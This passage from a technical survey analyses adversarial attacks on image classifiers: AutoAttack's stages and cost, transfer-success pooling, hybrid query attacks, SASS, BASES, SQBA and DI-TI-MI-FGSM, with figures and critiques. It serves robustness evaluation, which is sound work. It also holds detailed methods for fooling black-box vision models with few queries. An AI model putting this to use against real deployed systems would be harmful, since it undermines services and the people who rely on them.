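Nafi and colleagues tested whether the trained weights matter by replacing them with random ones 100 times and averaging the results. The trained weights gave both higher success and higher SSIM, so training raised success without distorting the images more. Random weights are a weak baseline, though, because they spread the mixture over every attack in the pool.

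DASH does well even with a small pool of attacks. With only PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, three stages averaged 98.16%, with an SSIM of 90.75. A pool of nine attacks without None or FAB averaged 95.43%, less than the pool of three, with an SSIM of 92.35. The full pool, which includes both, averaged 99.77%, with an SSIM of 94.43. Including None may account for much of the improvement in appearance, because it lets training scale down a whole stage. All the pools in this experiment contained the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the results don't show how DASH would do without it.

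The evaluation lacks a comparison with a chain that doesn't mix attacks, either repeating one attack three times or using a different one at each stage, adjusted to the same SSIM as DASH. Such a chain would need far fewer gradient evaluations than DASH, which runs eleven operations per stage. If it transferred as well as DASH, the gain would come from chaining and the larger changes that chaining allows, and the learned mixture would add computation without improving transfer.

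## Running the next attack only on images that survived: AutoAttack

CAA and DASH run every stage on every image, whereas a fallback cascade drops an image as soon as one attack fools the model. The standard example is AutoAttack, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced to test defended models with white-box access.

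Many defences had looked strong because their makers tested them only with PGD or a weaker attack, often with badly chosen settings. AutoAttack's four attacks have fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. It is still in common use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images for each model.

### The four attacks

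The sequence starts with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size as it runs. It tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. After 22 of its 100 iterations, APGD-CE checks how many steps raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. It repeats this check at later points.

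Cross-entropy has a weakness that better steps can't fix. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A model with very large logits can cause this without being any harder to fool. The second attack, APGD-T, therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form is

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{Z_{\text{wrong}} - Z_{\text{correct}}}{Z_{\text{1st}} - Z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

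Here $Z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, while $Z_{\text{1st}}$ and $Z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is $-2/5 = -0.4$. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises $p_y$ from about 88% to a value the computer rounds to 100%, but the DLR loss stays at −0.4.

APGD-T uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong label at a time. It runs nine times, once for each of the wrong labels that score highest on the clean image, and can find failures that an untargeted attack misses. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 48.4% accuracy against the untargeted version after five random restarts, and 35.9% against APGD-T.

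For each of nine wrong labels, the third attack, FAB-T, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary into that label. The last, Square, changes random square patches and keeps a change if it improves the loss. Square needs only the model's scores, so it can work where a defence makes gradients useless. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran each attack separately and then counted an image as broken if any of the four had broken it. These are the robust accuracies on four CIFAR-10 defences, at budgets of about 8/255:

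| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Defence B | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Defence C | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes its gradients unreliable. FAB-T failed against it, and Square was the most effective attack.

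On 17 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, accuracy under all four attacks was less than a quarter of a point below accuracy under the best single attack. Combining them helps mainly because the tester doesn't know beforehand which attack will fail. APGD-CE alone would have overestimated Defence B's accuracy by 89 points. For 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the defence's developers had published, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten points.

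### How survivors determine the cost

Skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken doesn't change the final robust accuracy, apart from the effect of random starts. Each attack begins from the clean image, so it can break the same images whether it runs first or last, and the order affects only the amount of computation.

Suppose two models, one sturdy and one fragile, each label 1,000 clean images correctly. The table measures computation in forward and backward passes through the network because Square uses no gradients. A gradient evaluation takes one pass of each kind, and FAB-T needs an extra forward pass per iteration. The table assumes that each attack completes its full run on every image it receives.

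| Attack | Passes per image | Sturdy model: images attacked | Total passes | Fragile model: images attacked | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| APGD-T | 1,800 | 700 | 1,260,000 | 100 | 180,000 |
| FAB-T | 2,700 | 680 | 1,836,000 | 20 | 54,000 |
| Square | 5,000 | 680 | 3,400,000 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Sum | 9,700 | | 6,696,000 | | 534,000 |

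Running all four attacks on every image would take 9.7 million passes. The fallback rule avoids 94% of these passes on the fragile model but only 31% on the sturdy one, where the two attacks that need the most passes run on 680 images and break none of them. Putting Square first would take even more passes, since it would then run on all 1,000 images.

Better defences therefore make the test slower. According to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), evaluating two recent robust models takes about 115 and 177 hours on a single GPU.

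### Removing stages

In *Less is More?*, a July 2025 conference paper, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each stage contributes. They ran the first attack alone, then the first two, then the first three, then all four, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They tested three robust networks of different designs (WideResNet-28-10, PreActResNet-18 and the transformer XCiT-L12) and a ResNet-18 with the k-winners-take-all defence.

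The table gives success rates over all 1,000 images at a budget of 8/255, with the running time in brackets. These runs used random starts.

| Stages | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6 (73 s) | 38.8 (19 s) | 40.0 (214 s) | 65.6 (21 s) |
| + APGD-T | 32.2 (556 s) | 41.4 (140 s) | 41.9 (1,392 s) | 76.7 (197 s) |
| + FAB-T | 32.2 (1,257 s) | 41.4 (307 s) | 42.0 (3,109 s) | 76.7 (362 s) |
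| + Square | 32.2 (2,452 s) | 41.4 (545 s) | 42.0 (6,041 s) | 86.3 (693 s) |

On the three ordinary robust networks, stopping after APGD-T saves about three-quarters of the time and misses one image in 3,000. On the fourth model, it saves 72% of the time but misses 96 images in 1,000, all of which Square breaks. The pass counts also match the worked example. On the WideResNet, Square added an average of 3,393 passes per image, or almost exactly 5,000 for each of the 67.8% of images still unbroken.

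Melis and colleagues also tried removing the random starts from the sequences and averaging gradients over random transformations of the image, but neither change made a consistent difference. They recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full sequence for models whose gradients may be masked.

The evidence for dropping FAB-T is fairly good, but it doesn't show that FAB-T is weak. Melis and colleagues always added stages in the same order, so FAB-T only attacked images that APGD-T had failed to break. In Croce and Hein's separate runs, FAB-T alone came within half a point of APGD-T on most of the CIFAR-10 models. If FAB-T had gone first, APGD-T might have looked almost as redundant. Attacks like FAB-T, which look for the smallest successful change, also remain in use, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds entire ensembles from them.

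Dropping Square is riskier. Melis and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, Square was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine models that Croce and Hein tested. A tester also can't always tell whether a model hides its gradients. One precaution that takes little compute is to run Square on a small sample of survivors first. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square broke about 41% of the survivors, so a sample of 20 would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

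A stage can also be worth replacing. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start APGD on the cross-entropy loss and then switch to DLR, without targeting particular labels. They report that this is almost as effective as targeted APGD and takes much less computation. The DLR phase starts from the image produced by the cross-entropy phase, so their attack is a small relay cascade that could replace a fallback stage.

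AutoAE, the search by Liu and colleagues, automatically deletes the shorter run if its finished list contains the same attack twice. The search also stops when no further attack would succeed on another image.

### Why the design needs feedback

When the target is hidden, AutoAttack has to query it to check whether each image survived. An attacker without queries would have to check against the surrogate instead, which gives the wrong list of survivors. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked one ResNet-50 with PGD and tested the images on another trained on the same data. The images fooled the first model 98% of the time and the second about 20% of the time. At those rates, a fallback cascade that checked 1,000 images against the surrogate would pass only 20 to its next attack, although about 800 had failed to fool the target.

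FAB-T is probably a poor choice for transfer. Croce and Hein leave FAB out when they test randomised defences, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small variation in the classifier would probably restore the correct label. A separately trained target is likely to differ from the attacked classifier by more than that.

### Pooled success and a single submission

Suppose attack A fools the target on 50% of images, attack B on 45%, and both on 35%. Out of 1,000 images, 350 fall to both attacks, 150 only to A, 100 only to B and 400 to neither. At least one attack works on 600, so pooled success is

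$$50\% + 45\% - 35\% = 60\%$$

An attacker who can submit only one version of each image and gets no feedback does best by always submitting A's version, which succeeds on 50% of the images. To reach 60%, the attacker could submit A's version of all 1,000 images, find out which 500 failed, and submit B's version of those. This takes 1,500 submissions and feedback on each of the first 1,000.

A paper that reports 60% as the cascade's transfer success therefore overstates by ten points what the first attacker could achieve. Mao and colleagues may have reported CAA's transfer results this way, but the published evidence is inconclusive. Outside white-box tests, pooling fairly measures only an attacker who can submit every version and needs just one to work.

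The overstatement can grow with the number of attacks, even if each one is weak. If ten attacks each succeed independently on 20% of images, their pooled success is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, although a single submission still succeeds only 20% of the time.

Real attacks overlap much more than that. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) counts how many attacks transfer for each input, a useful way to report this overlap. Pooled success is the share of inputs with a count of at least one, and the average success of a single attack is the average count divided by the number of attacks.

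A defence provides indirect evidence of overlap. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD images made on four public models, then attacked it with 264 combinations of 24 surrogates and 11 algorithms. The network kept 90.3% accuracy under the strongest of the four combinations it had trained on and 88.6% under the strongest of all 264. They suggest that transfer attacks may be more alike than researchers had expected. If so, pooling would inflate results less, but a second attack would also add less.

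Sitawarin and colleagues report accuracy under whichever of the 264 combinations is strongest over the whole test set, rather than counting an image as fooled if any combination succeeds on it. This matches an attacker who has one submission per image and knows which combination is strongest. They argue that an attacker can learn this with a few queries, and cite *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023), which presents a method for picking a surrogate after a few preliminary queries to the target. Choosing one combination for the whole test set takes far less feedback than checking every image.

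An attacker with no queries could use extra surrogates to choose between versions. Levy and colleagues make the adversarial image on one model and score it on three others. The score is 1 minus the average probability that those three models give to the correct label. If they give it probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 on A's version, that version scores 0.70. If they give it 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1 on B's version, that version scores 0.85, so the attacker submits B's.

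They report success rates close to the best possible when the attacker can submit only the few highest-scoring images. But much of that gain comes from picking easy images, and a robustness test has to use the images it is given. In their other experiment, which fits a cascade better, they make 27 versions of each image with PGD and submit only the highest-scoring one.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that nobody can predict whether a particular example will fool the target without knowing the target's inner parameters. That rules out the certainty wanted by an attacker who can't tolerate a single failure, but a selector can be useful just by improving the odds. In the example with attacks A and B, the choice matters for only 250 images, and A's version is the right choice for 150 of them. A selector would have to be right on more than 60% of those images to beat using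 A alone.

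## Adding queries to the target: hybrid batch attacks and sequential selection

A fallback cascade requires knowing which images failed to fool the target, and an attacker can find this out by querying it. But queries take time, may cost money and can give the attacker away, so a robustness test should also count the queries needed for each success. The attacker can use queries to improve each image, as Square does, or to choose between surrogates or attacks, which can take far fewer queries.

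### Starting a search from a failed transfer

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, put a transfer attack in front of a query-based search. Their loop handles one image at a time:

1. The attacker runs 100 steps of PGD on several surrogates at once.
2. They submit the result to the target. If it transfers, they have spent one query and go on to the next image.
3. If it fails, a query-based search starts from the failed image. The perturbation budget still applies to the distance from the clean image.
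4. The attacker saves the images and labels that the search produced, and periodically retrains the surrogates on them.

The searches were NES and AutoZOOM. Like SPSA, they estimate the gradient from the target's scores for randomly altered copies of the image, so every step takes more than one query.

Suya and colleagues also considered steering the search with the surrogates' gradients. They dropped the idea because surrogate and target gradients were almost perpendicular.

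The table compares each search started from the clean image with the same search run after a transfer stage. Against ordinary models, the attack had to produce a label to which the model assigned a very low probability. Against adversarially trained models, any wrong label counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 (about 13/255) for the other two datasets. Queries per success is the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

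| Target | Transferred at once (%) | Search | Success without → with transfer stage (%) | Queries per success without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8 | AutoZOOM | 91.3 → 98.9 | 1,610 → 282 |
| | | NES | 77.5 → 89.2 | 3,284 → 1,000 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.1 | AutoZOOM | 7.5 → 7.5 | 50,102 → 49,776 |
| | | NES | 4.7 → 5.5 | 83,881 → 69,275 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6 | AutoZOOM | 92.9 → 98.2 | 1,203 → 276 |
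| | | NES | 98.8 → 99.8 | 1,091 → 340 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1 | AutoZOOM | 64.3 → 65.3 | 2,632 → 2,532 |
| | | NES | 38.1 → 38.0 | 7,371 → 7,317 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4 | AutoZOOM | 95.4 → 98.0 | 44,354 → 30,089 |
| | | NES | 100.0 → 100.0 | 18,797 → 14,430 |

The transfer stage reduced the number of queries by 23% to 82% on ordinary models, but made little difference on most adversarially trained ones. For ImageNet, Suya and colleagues give a limit of 10,000 queries per image, but NES succeeded on every image and averaged well over that many queries, so the real limit must have been higher.

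### The expected number of queries

Suppose a fraction $p$ of images transfers at once, and each remaining image needs $Q$ further queries. Every image takes one query for the transfer check, so the expected number per image is

$$E = 1 + (1-p)\,Q$$

If 60% of images transfer and the rest need 1,000 more queries each, the average is 401 queries per image, including one to test whether the image transfers. If only 5% transfer, the average is 951. For NES on ImageNet, a transfer rate of $p = 0.034$ and a mean of $Q = 14{,}939$ further queries for the remaining images give an average of 14,432, close to the published 14,430.

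The transfer check is nearly always worth making. If the search takes 1,000 queries with or without the check, checking saves queries overall when more than one image in 1,000 transfers.

The same formula separates two benefits of the transfer stage. Some images need no search, and the others get a better starting point. NES needed 19,030 queries when it started from clean images on the ImageNet images that didn't transfer. An attacker who only skipped the successful transfers would therefore need $1 + 0.966 \times 19{,}030 = 18{,}384$ queries per image, about 400 fewer than the plain search. The better starting points save another 4,000.

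On CIFAR-10, skipping the successful transfers would bring NES from 1,091 queries down to about 595, ignoring the 1% of images on which the search failed. Failed transfers account for the remaining drop to 340, because they give the search better starting points. On ImageNet, nearly all the benefit came from failed transfers.

$Q$ should come from the images that didn't transfer, because images that transfer tend to be easy for the search too. On CIFAR-10, the images that didn't transfer needed 1,632 queries from a clean start, compared with 1,091 for all images. Using the overall average for $Q$ would therefore make the hybrid attack look better than it is.

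### Retraining the surrogates helped only on MNIST

Suya and colleagues tested the other idea, retraining, by adding it to the full hybrid attack. On the ordinary MNIST model, it raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to about 75% and reduced AutoZOOM's queries per success from 282 to 194. But on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 19.7% and increased AutoZOOM's queries per success from 276 to 459. They did not try it on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

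Suya and colleagues suspect that the saved images are too similar for a CIFAR-10 model to learn much from them. The training set may have made this worse, since it began with only the 1,000 images under attack. Retraining on a small, unusual set of images can damage what a network has learned, though MNIST models probably withstand it because digits are simple. Mixing in ordinary training images, as Suya and colleagues suggest, would test this explanation.

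Changing the surrogates worked better than retraining them. Images made on three ordinary surrogates had rarely fooled the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, so Suya and colleagues replaced these surrogates with two adversarially trained ones. The transfer rate rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the transfer stage reduced AutoZOOM's queries by 20.5% instead of 3.8%. Against the ordinary model, however, images made on the new surrogates transferred only 18.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for images made on the ordinary ones.

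Using all five surrogates didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, attacks made with the combined set transferred to the ordinary model 63.5% of the time and to the adversarially trained one 9.5% of the time. The attack probably concentrated on the ordinary surrogates, whose losses are easier to change.

### Ranking images by expected cost

An attacker who only wants a few successes can start with the images that seem easiest. The best order depends on both the chance $p$ that an image transfers and the number of queries $Q$ that a search would take if it doesn't. An image with a 50% chance of transferring and a 400-query search takes 201 queries on average, while one with a 20% chance and a 200-query search takes 161.

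Suya and colleagues avoid estimating both numbers by splitting the attack into two phases. First, they check every image for transfer, starting with those that fooled the most surrogates in the fewest PGD steps. Then they search from the failures in order of the target's loss, which they already know from the transfer check. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the loss is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, computed from the logarithms of the target's probabilities.

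If the target gives an image a 60% probability for the correct label and 30% for the most likely wrong label, the loss is 0.69. For a second image with probabilities of 90% and 5%, the loss is 2.89, so the first image goes ahead of the second.

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, finding ten adversarial examples among 1,000 images took 24,054 queries when the attacker searched each image to the end in random order. The two-phase strategy took 20.4 queries. Most of the saving came from checking all the transfers first rather than from ranking, since checking them first in random order took only 100.8 queries.

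Ranking the images mattered more once the attacker had used up the adversarial examples that transferred directly. Ten further successes took 26,336 queries with the images in random order, 3,465 when they were ranked using the surrogates, and 1,248 when they were ranked by the target's loss. The last total seems to include the 1,000 queries used to check for transfers, in which case each new success took about 25 queries.

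The ranking of transfers is less convincing on ImageNet. The first success took 28 queries, compared with 15,046 for searching images at random. But three or four of the 100 images transferred, so checking for transfers in random order should find one after 20 to 25 queries. The later phase reduced the queries needed for ten successes from 285,855 to 78,844.

None of this changes robust accuracy if the tester runs the attack to the end on every image. The ranking is for estimating how few queries an attacker who can choose the images would need to find some failures.

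### Spending queries once per target

No set of surrogates worked well on both kinds of CIFAR-10 model, so Suya and colleagues suggest trying several sets on the first few images and keeping the best. In *Sequential Architecture-Agnostic Black-Box Attack Design and Analysis*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2023) turn a similar idea into a formal test called Sequential Attack Strategy Selection (SASS). It chooses among $K$ candidates, each of which pairs an attack with a surrogate, such as PGD with ResNet-50.

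In each round, the attacker submits one altered image per candidate and gives candidate $i$ a success score $q_i$, which is 1 minus the probability the target gives to the correct label. If the target returns only labels, the attacker submits several images per candidate and uses the share that the target mislabels. For every pair of candidates, the attacker updates a running total:

$$\Lambda_{ij} \leftarrow \Lambda_{ij} + \ln \frac{q_i}{q_j}$$

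The test stops when any of these totals goes beyond $h$ or $-h$, where

$$h = -\ln\frac{\beta}{K-1}$$

and $\beta$ is the chance of a wrong choice that the attacker will accept. The leading candidate then attacks all the images.

With two candidates and $\beta = 0.05$, the threshold is $h = 3.00$. If one candidate scores 0.9 and the other 0.3 every time, each round adds $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to the total. The total is 2.20 after two rounds and 3.30 after three, so it passes the threshold after six queries. With only labels and ten images per candidate in each round, three rounds would take 60 queries.

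Mumcu and Yilmaz tested a version with four candidates on ten ImageNet classifiers, five convolutional and five transformers. The candidates used PGD on Inception v3, ResNet-50, DeiT-S and ViT-B, of which the last two are transformers. The target returned only labels, and each candidate submitted five images per round. Success is the target's error rate on 5,000 altered images, so it includes mistakes that the target would have made anyway. These averages come from the published results for each target:

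| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | Six targets not used as surrogates | Average queries per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on Inception v3 | 77.7 | 44.8 | 60.3 | 0 |
| PGD on DeiT-S | 80.7 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 0 |
| SASS, $h = 0.8$ | 86.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 28 |
| SASS, $h = 8$ | 93.3 | 88.9 | 87.5 | 306 |

With the higher threshold, SASS has the best average on both kinds of network. But four of the ten targets were also surrogates, so choosing the matching candidate gave the attacker the target's exact weights. On the other six, SASS succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 87.1% for always using PGD on DeiT-S, which needs no queries.

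An attacker wouldn't know beforehand that DeiT-S was a good surrogate, and one who picked Inception v3 would have done much worse. SASS is therefore useful for avoiding a bad choice, at least when some candidate transfers. In another test, with ViT-B as the target and candidates built on Inception v3 and DeiT-S, SASS picked the better candidate 98.1% of the time, but its attacks succeeded only 52% of the time.

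This limitation is much more serious when the attack must produce a chosen label. Such attacks transferred between Inception v3, ResNet-50 and ViT-B less than 0.3% of the time. SASS reached a 98.36% success rate against Inception v3 with about 56 queries, compared with 2.7 million for a label-only version of NES. However, Inception v3 was again one of the surrogates SASS used.

### Are success scores likelihoods?

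The formula for $h$ comes from a classical statistical test in which $q_i$ is a likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed response if hypothesis $i$ is true. A success score is the observed response itself, so it measures how well an attack worked on one image but doesn't give the probability of that result on any particular architecture.

This can break the error bound even with two candidates. Suppose attack A scores 0.9 on 55% of images and 0.3 on the rest, while attack B scores 0.9 on 45% and 0.3 on the rest, independently of A. A round favours A with probability $0.55^2 = 0.3025$ and B with probability $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the first attack to get three rounds ahead wins, and the chance that it is B is

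$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.3025/0.2025)^3} \approx 23\%$$

The formula promised at most 5%. The mistake wouldn't matter much here, because A's average score is 0.63 and B's is 0.57.

With more than two candidates, the stopping rule can also end the test too early. The test ends when any one candidate is far enough ahead of any other, so a very weak candidate can end it before there is a clear gap between the best two.

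The results of Mumcu and Yilmaz contain a likely example. With five candidates and a threshold of 40, the formula gives a chance of error below one in $10^{16}$, but SASS succeeded only 69.0% of the time against ViT-B. One candidate used ViT-B itself and had reached 100% in the four-candidate version, so at least 31% of the choices must have been wrong.

Those tests lasted fewer than five rounds on average. With five images per candidate, the lowest score above zero is 0.2, so a round can add at most $\ln 5 = 1.61$. Reaching a threshold of 40 should therefore take at least 25 rounds. Most tests must have ended earlier because all five of a candidate's images failed to fool the target, which makes the ratio infinite and so puts it above any threshold.

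An attacker could get real likelihoods by first running every candidate on their own models. If images made on ResNet-50 fool 80% of convolutional networks and 30% of transformers, then a failure has a likelihood of 0.2 under the hypothesis that the target is convolutional and 0.7 under the hypothesis that it is a transformer. The attacker would also have to wait until one hypothesis led all the others. Without those changes, SASS is a sensible way to compare attacks, but its threshold is just a setting to tune.

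### Adjusting the weights of the surrogates

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses many surrogates, rather than picking one, and adjusts their weights. The method, BASES, starts with 20 surrogates, each weighted 0.05, and runs ten steps of PGD on their weighted loss. If the resulting image doesn't fool the target, the attacker takes one surrogate and tries its weight at 0.055 and at 0.045, rescaling all the weights each time to add up to 1. The attacker submits the two new images this produces, keeps the weights that gave the lower loss on the target, and moves on to the next surrogate.

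The search adjusts only 20 numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a search over pixels. Every image it submits is also the product of a complete ensemble attack, so even a poor choice of weights has a fair chance of success.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a chosen target label for each image. BASES could make up to 50 queries per image, and the other methods up to 500. TREMBA searches through the inputs of a trained image generator, and GFCS follows the gradient of one surrogate at a time. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

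| Target | TREMBA | GFCS | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.2%, 92 | 89.1%, 101 | 95.9%, 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.5%, 70 | 95.2%, 76 | 99.4%, 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 85.1%, 100 | 92.9%, 86 | 99.7%, 1.8 |

Much of this success comes from the first query, which is an ordinary ensemble attack with equal weights. It succeeded on 54% of images against VGG-19 and 75.5% against DenseNet-121. When any wrong label counted as a success, the first query succeeded more than 94% of the time, so the weight search could improve the result only slightly.

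The weights may not account for all of the remaining gain, because the pseudocode seems to pass the previous perturbation into the next round, which would give later images more PGD steps as well as new weights. A run with the same number of steps but fixed weights would show how much the search itself adds.

The same paper compares BASES with a hybrid attack in the style of Suya and colleagues, and the comparison depends heavily on how failures are counted. Both methods start from the same ensemble image. On DenseNet-121, the hybrid then ran Square on the 24.5% of images that didn't transfer, with a limit of 500 queries. Square succeeded on 33.9% of these, after 238 queries on average. The published mean for the hybrid is 24.5 queries, which matches an average over successful images only.

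If a share $s$ of the searches succeed and the others use up the limit $L$, the number of queries per success is

$$\frac{1 + (1-p)\,\big(sQ + (1-s)L\big)}{p + (1-p)\,s}$$

With $p = 0.755$, $s = 0.339$, $Q = 238$ and $L = 500$, this comes to about 121, five times the published figure. The same correction raises the mean for BASES only from 1.8 to about 2.1, because BASES rarely fails. The published means therefore understate the advantage of BASES.

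BASES saves queries by doing more computation. Each image takes ten PGD steps on 20 surrogates, or 200 gradient evaluations, which takes about 18 seconds on the graphics card used in the tests. With four surrogates, the attack takes 2.4 seconds but performs noticeably worse.

### When the target returns only labels

BASES needs confidence scores to compare its two new images. Without them, the attacker can run the weight search against a model they have, save the sequence of images, and submit these to the real target until one works. With VGG-19 as that model, this fooled five other ImageNet classifiers on nearly all of 100 images. The exception was ViT-L-16, a large transformer, where success rose from 18% on the first query to 63%. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer.

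A surrogate can also guide a label-only search directly. SQBA, introduced by Park, Miller and McLaughlin in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, starts from an image made with one surrogate gradient, then moves it closer to the clean image while keeping it misclassified. At each step, the attacker uses the surrogate to generate several directions and keeps the one that allows the smallest change. When progress stalls, SQBA switches to random directions and uses the target's labels to estimate which way to move.

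The table gives success rates on 1,000 correctly labelled images. The perturbation's overall length could be at most 10% of the image's. The SQBA columns use the better of the surrogates tried.

| Target | Best attack without a surrogate, 100 queries | SQBA, 100 queries | Best attack without a surrogate, 1,000 queries | SQBA, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 38.4 | 60.5 | 82.0 |
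| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 97.6 |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 5.5 | 33.8 | 24.6 | 55.2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 11.4 | 65.5 | 40.8 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | – | – | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| MobileNet-V2, adversarially trained | – | – | 27.6 | 31.9 |

The surrogate helps most when queries are scarce. It gives almost no advantage on adversarially trained targets, where ordinary surrogates also helped Suya and colleagues' search little. Park and colleagues didn't try adversarially trained surrogates, which made a clear difference in the earlier experiment.

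### What each method needs

| | Hybrid batch attack | SASS | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access tested | Confidence scores | Scores or labels | Scores, or labels with a stand-in model |
| Queries on ordinary models | 276 to 30,089 per success | 28 or 306 per target, with four candidates | 1.8 to 3.0 per successful image, for a chosen label |
| Need for good surrogates | Low: the search can continue without transfer | High: one candidate must transfer | High: the surrogates must be varied |

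The query counts in the first and last columns come from very different tests, so the gap between them isn't a fair measure of the two designs. On ImageNet, Suya and colleagues used three surrogates and a perturbation limit of about 13/255, and 3.4% of images transferred. BASES used 20 surrogates and a limit of 16/255, and its first image succeeded against DenseNet-121 75.5% of the time. The choice of label doesn't explain the gap, since BASES still reached 97% success with 2.2 queries when the attacker had to produce the least likely label.

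A better ensemble would help the hybrid attack too, but it would still need more queries than BASES. If 75.5% of its ImageNet images transferred and the others still needed 14,939 queries, the average would fall from 14,430 to about 3,660. The hybrid attack needs so many queries because it searches over pixels, which BASES doesn't do.

SASS can use the fewest queries on a large test because it chooses only once. For 5,000 images, 306 queries average 0.06 per image. After that choice, the attacker submits one version of each image and needs no further feedback, but an image that fails gets no second attempt.

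The hybrid attack's strength is that it can still succeed when transfer fails. NES eventually succeeded on every ImageNet image although hardly any had transferred, while BASES can submit only images that its surrogates help to create. A tester with enough queries could run BASES first, then start a pixel search from the images it fails to break. That search would probably need far more than 500 queries, since Square broke only a third of the remaining images within that limit in the DenseNet-121 comparison.

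## Combining the techniques in one attack loop instead of a chain

Many transfer techniques change only one part of a gradient step, so an attacker can use them all at every step of a single attack instead of running them one after another. DI-TI-MI-FGSM, the standard example, needs no more gradient evaluations than plain I-FGSM.

### Three techniques in one step

Input diversity (DI) changes the image before it is passed to the surrogate. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from training, where random changes to the images keep a network from overfitting. At each step, with probability $p = 0.5$, the attacker enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. The attacker uses this copy only to compute the gradient. Setting $p = 1$ gives better transfer but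 less success on the surrogate, because the attack then never computes a gradient on the unaltered image.

Translation invariance (TI) changes the gradient instead. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that defended models rely on different parts of an image than ordinary models do. To make the perturbation depend less on the regions the surrogate uses, they set out to raise the loss on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to $k$ pixels in each direction give $(2k+1)^2$ copies, or 441 for $k = 10$.

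TI computes one gradient instead of 441, on the assumption that a small shift barely changes the surrogate's gradient. Averaging over the shifted copies then amounts to blurring that gradient with a kernel $W$, a small grid of weights that are largest in the middle. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +6, −2 and +4, and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the middle pixel's blurred gradient is $1.5 - 1 + 1 = 1.5$. TI therefore raises a pixel that I-FGSM would have lowered.

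With momentum added, the whole attack is

$$\hat g_t = W * \nabla_x J(T(x_t;\, p),\, y)$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\hat g_t}{\|\hat g_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

DI is the random transformation $T$ inside the loss, TI is the blur $W *$, and momentum is the running sum $g$. Each step passes the current image and the running sum to the next, but no technique produces a finished adversarial example for another to refine. The attacker therefore doesn't have to decide when to switch attacks or what to pass between them.

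Xie and colleagues tested DI and momentum separately and together. The table gives average success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 15/255, on 5,000 images that every model had labelled correctly.

| Attack | Three ordinary targets | Three adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.8 | 2.6 |
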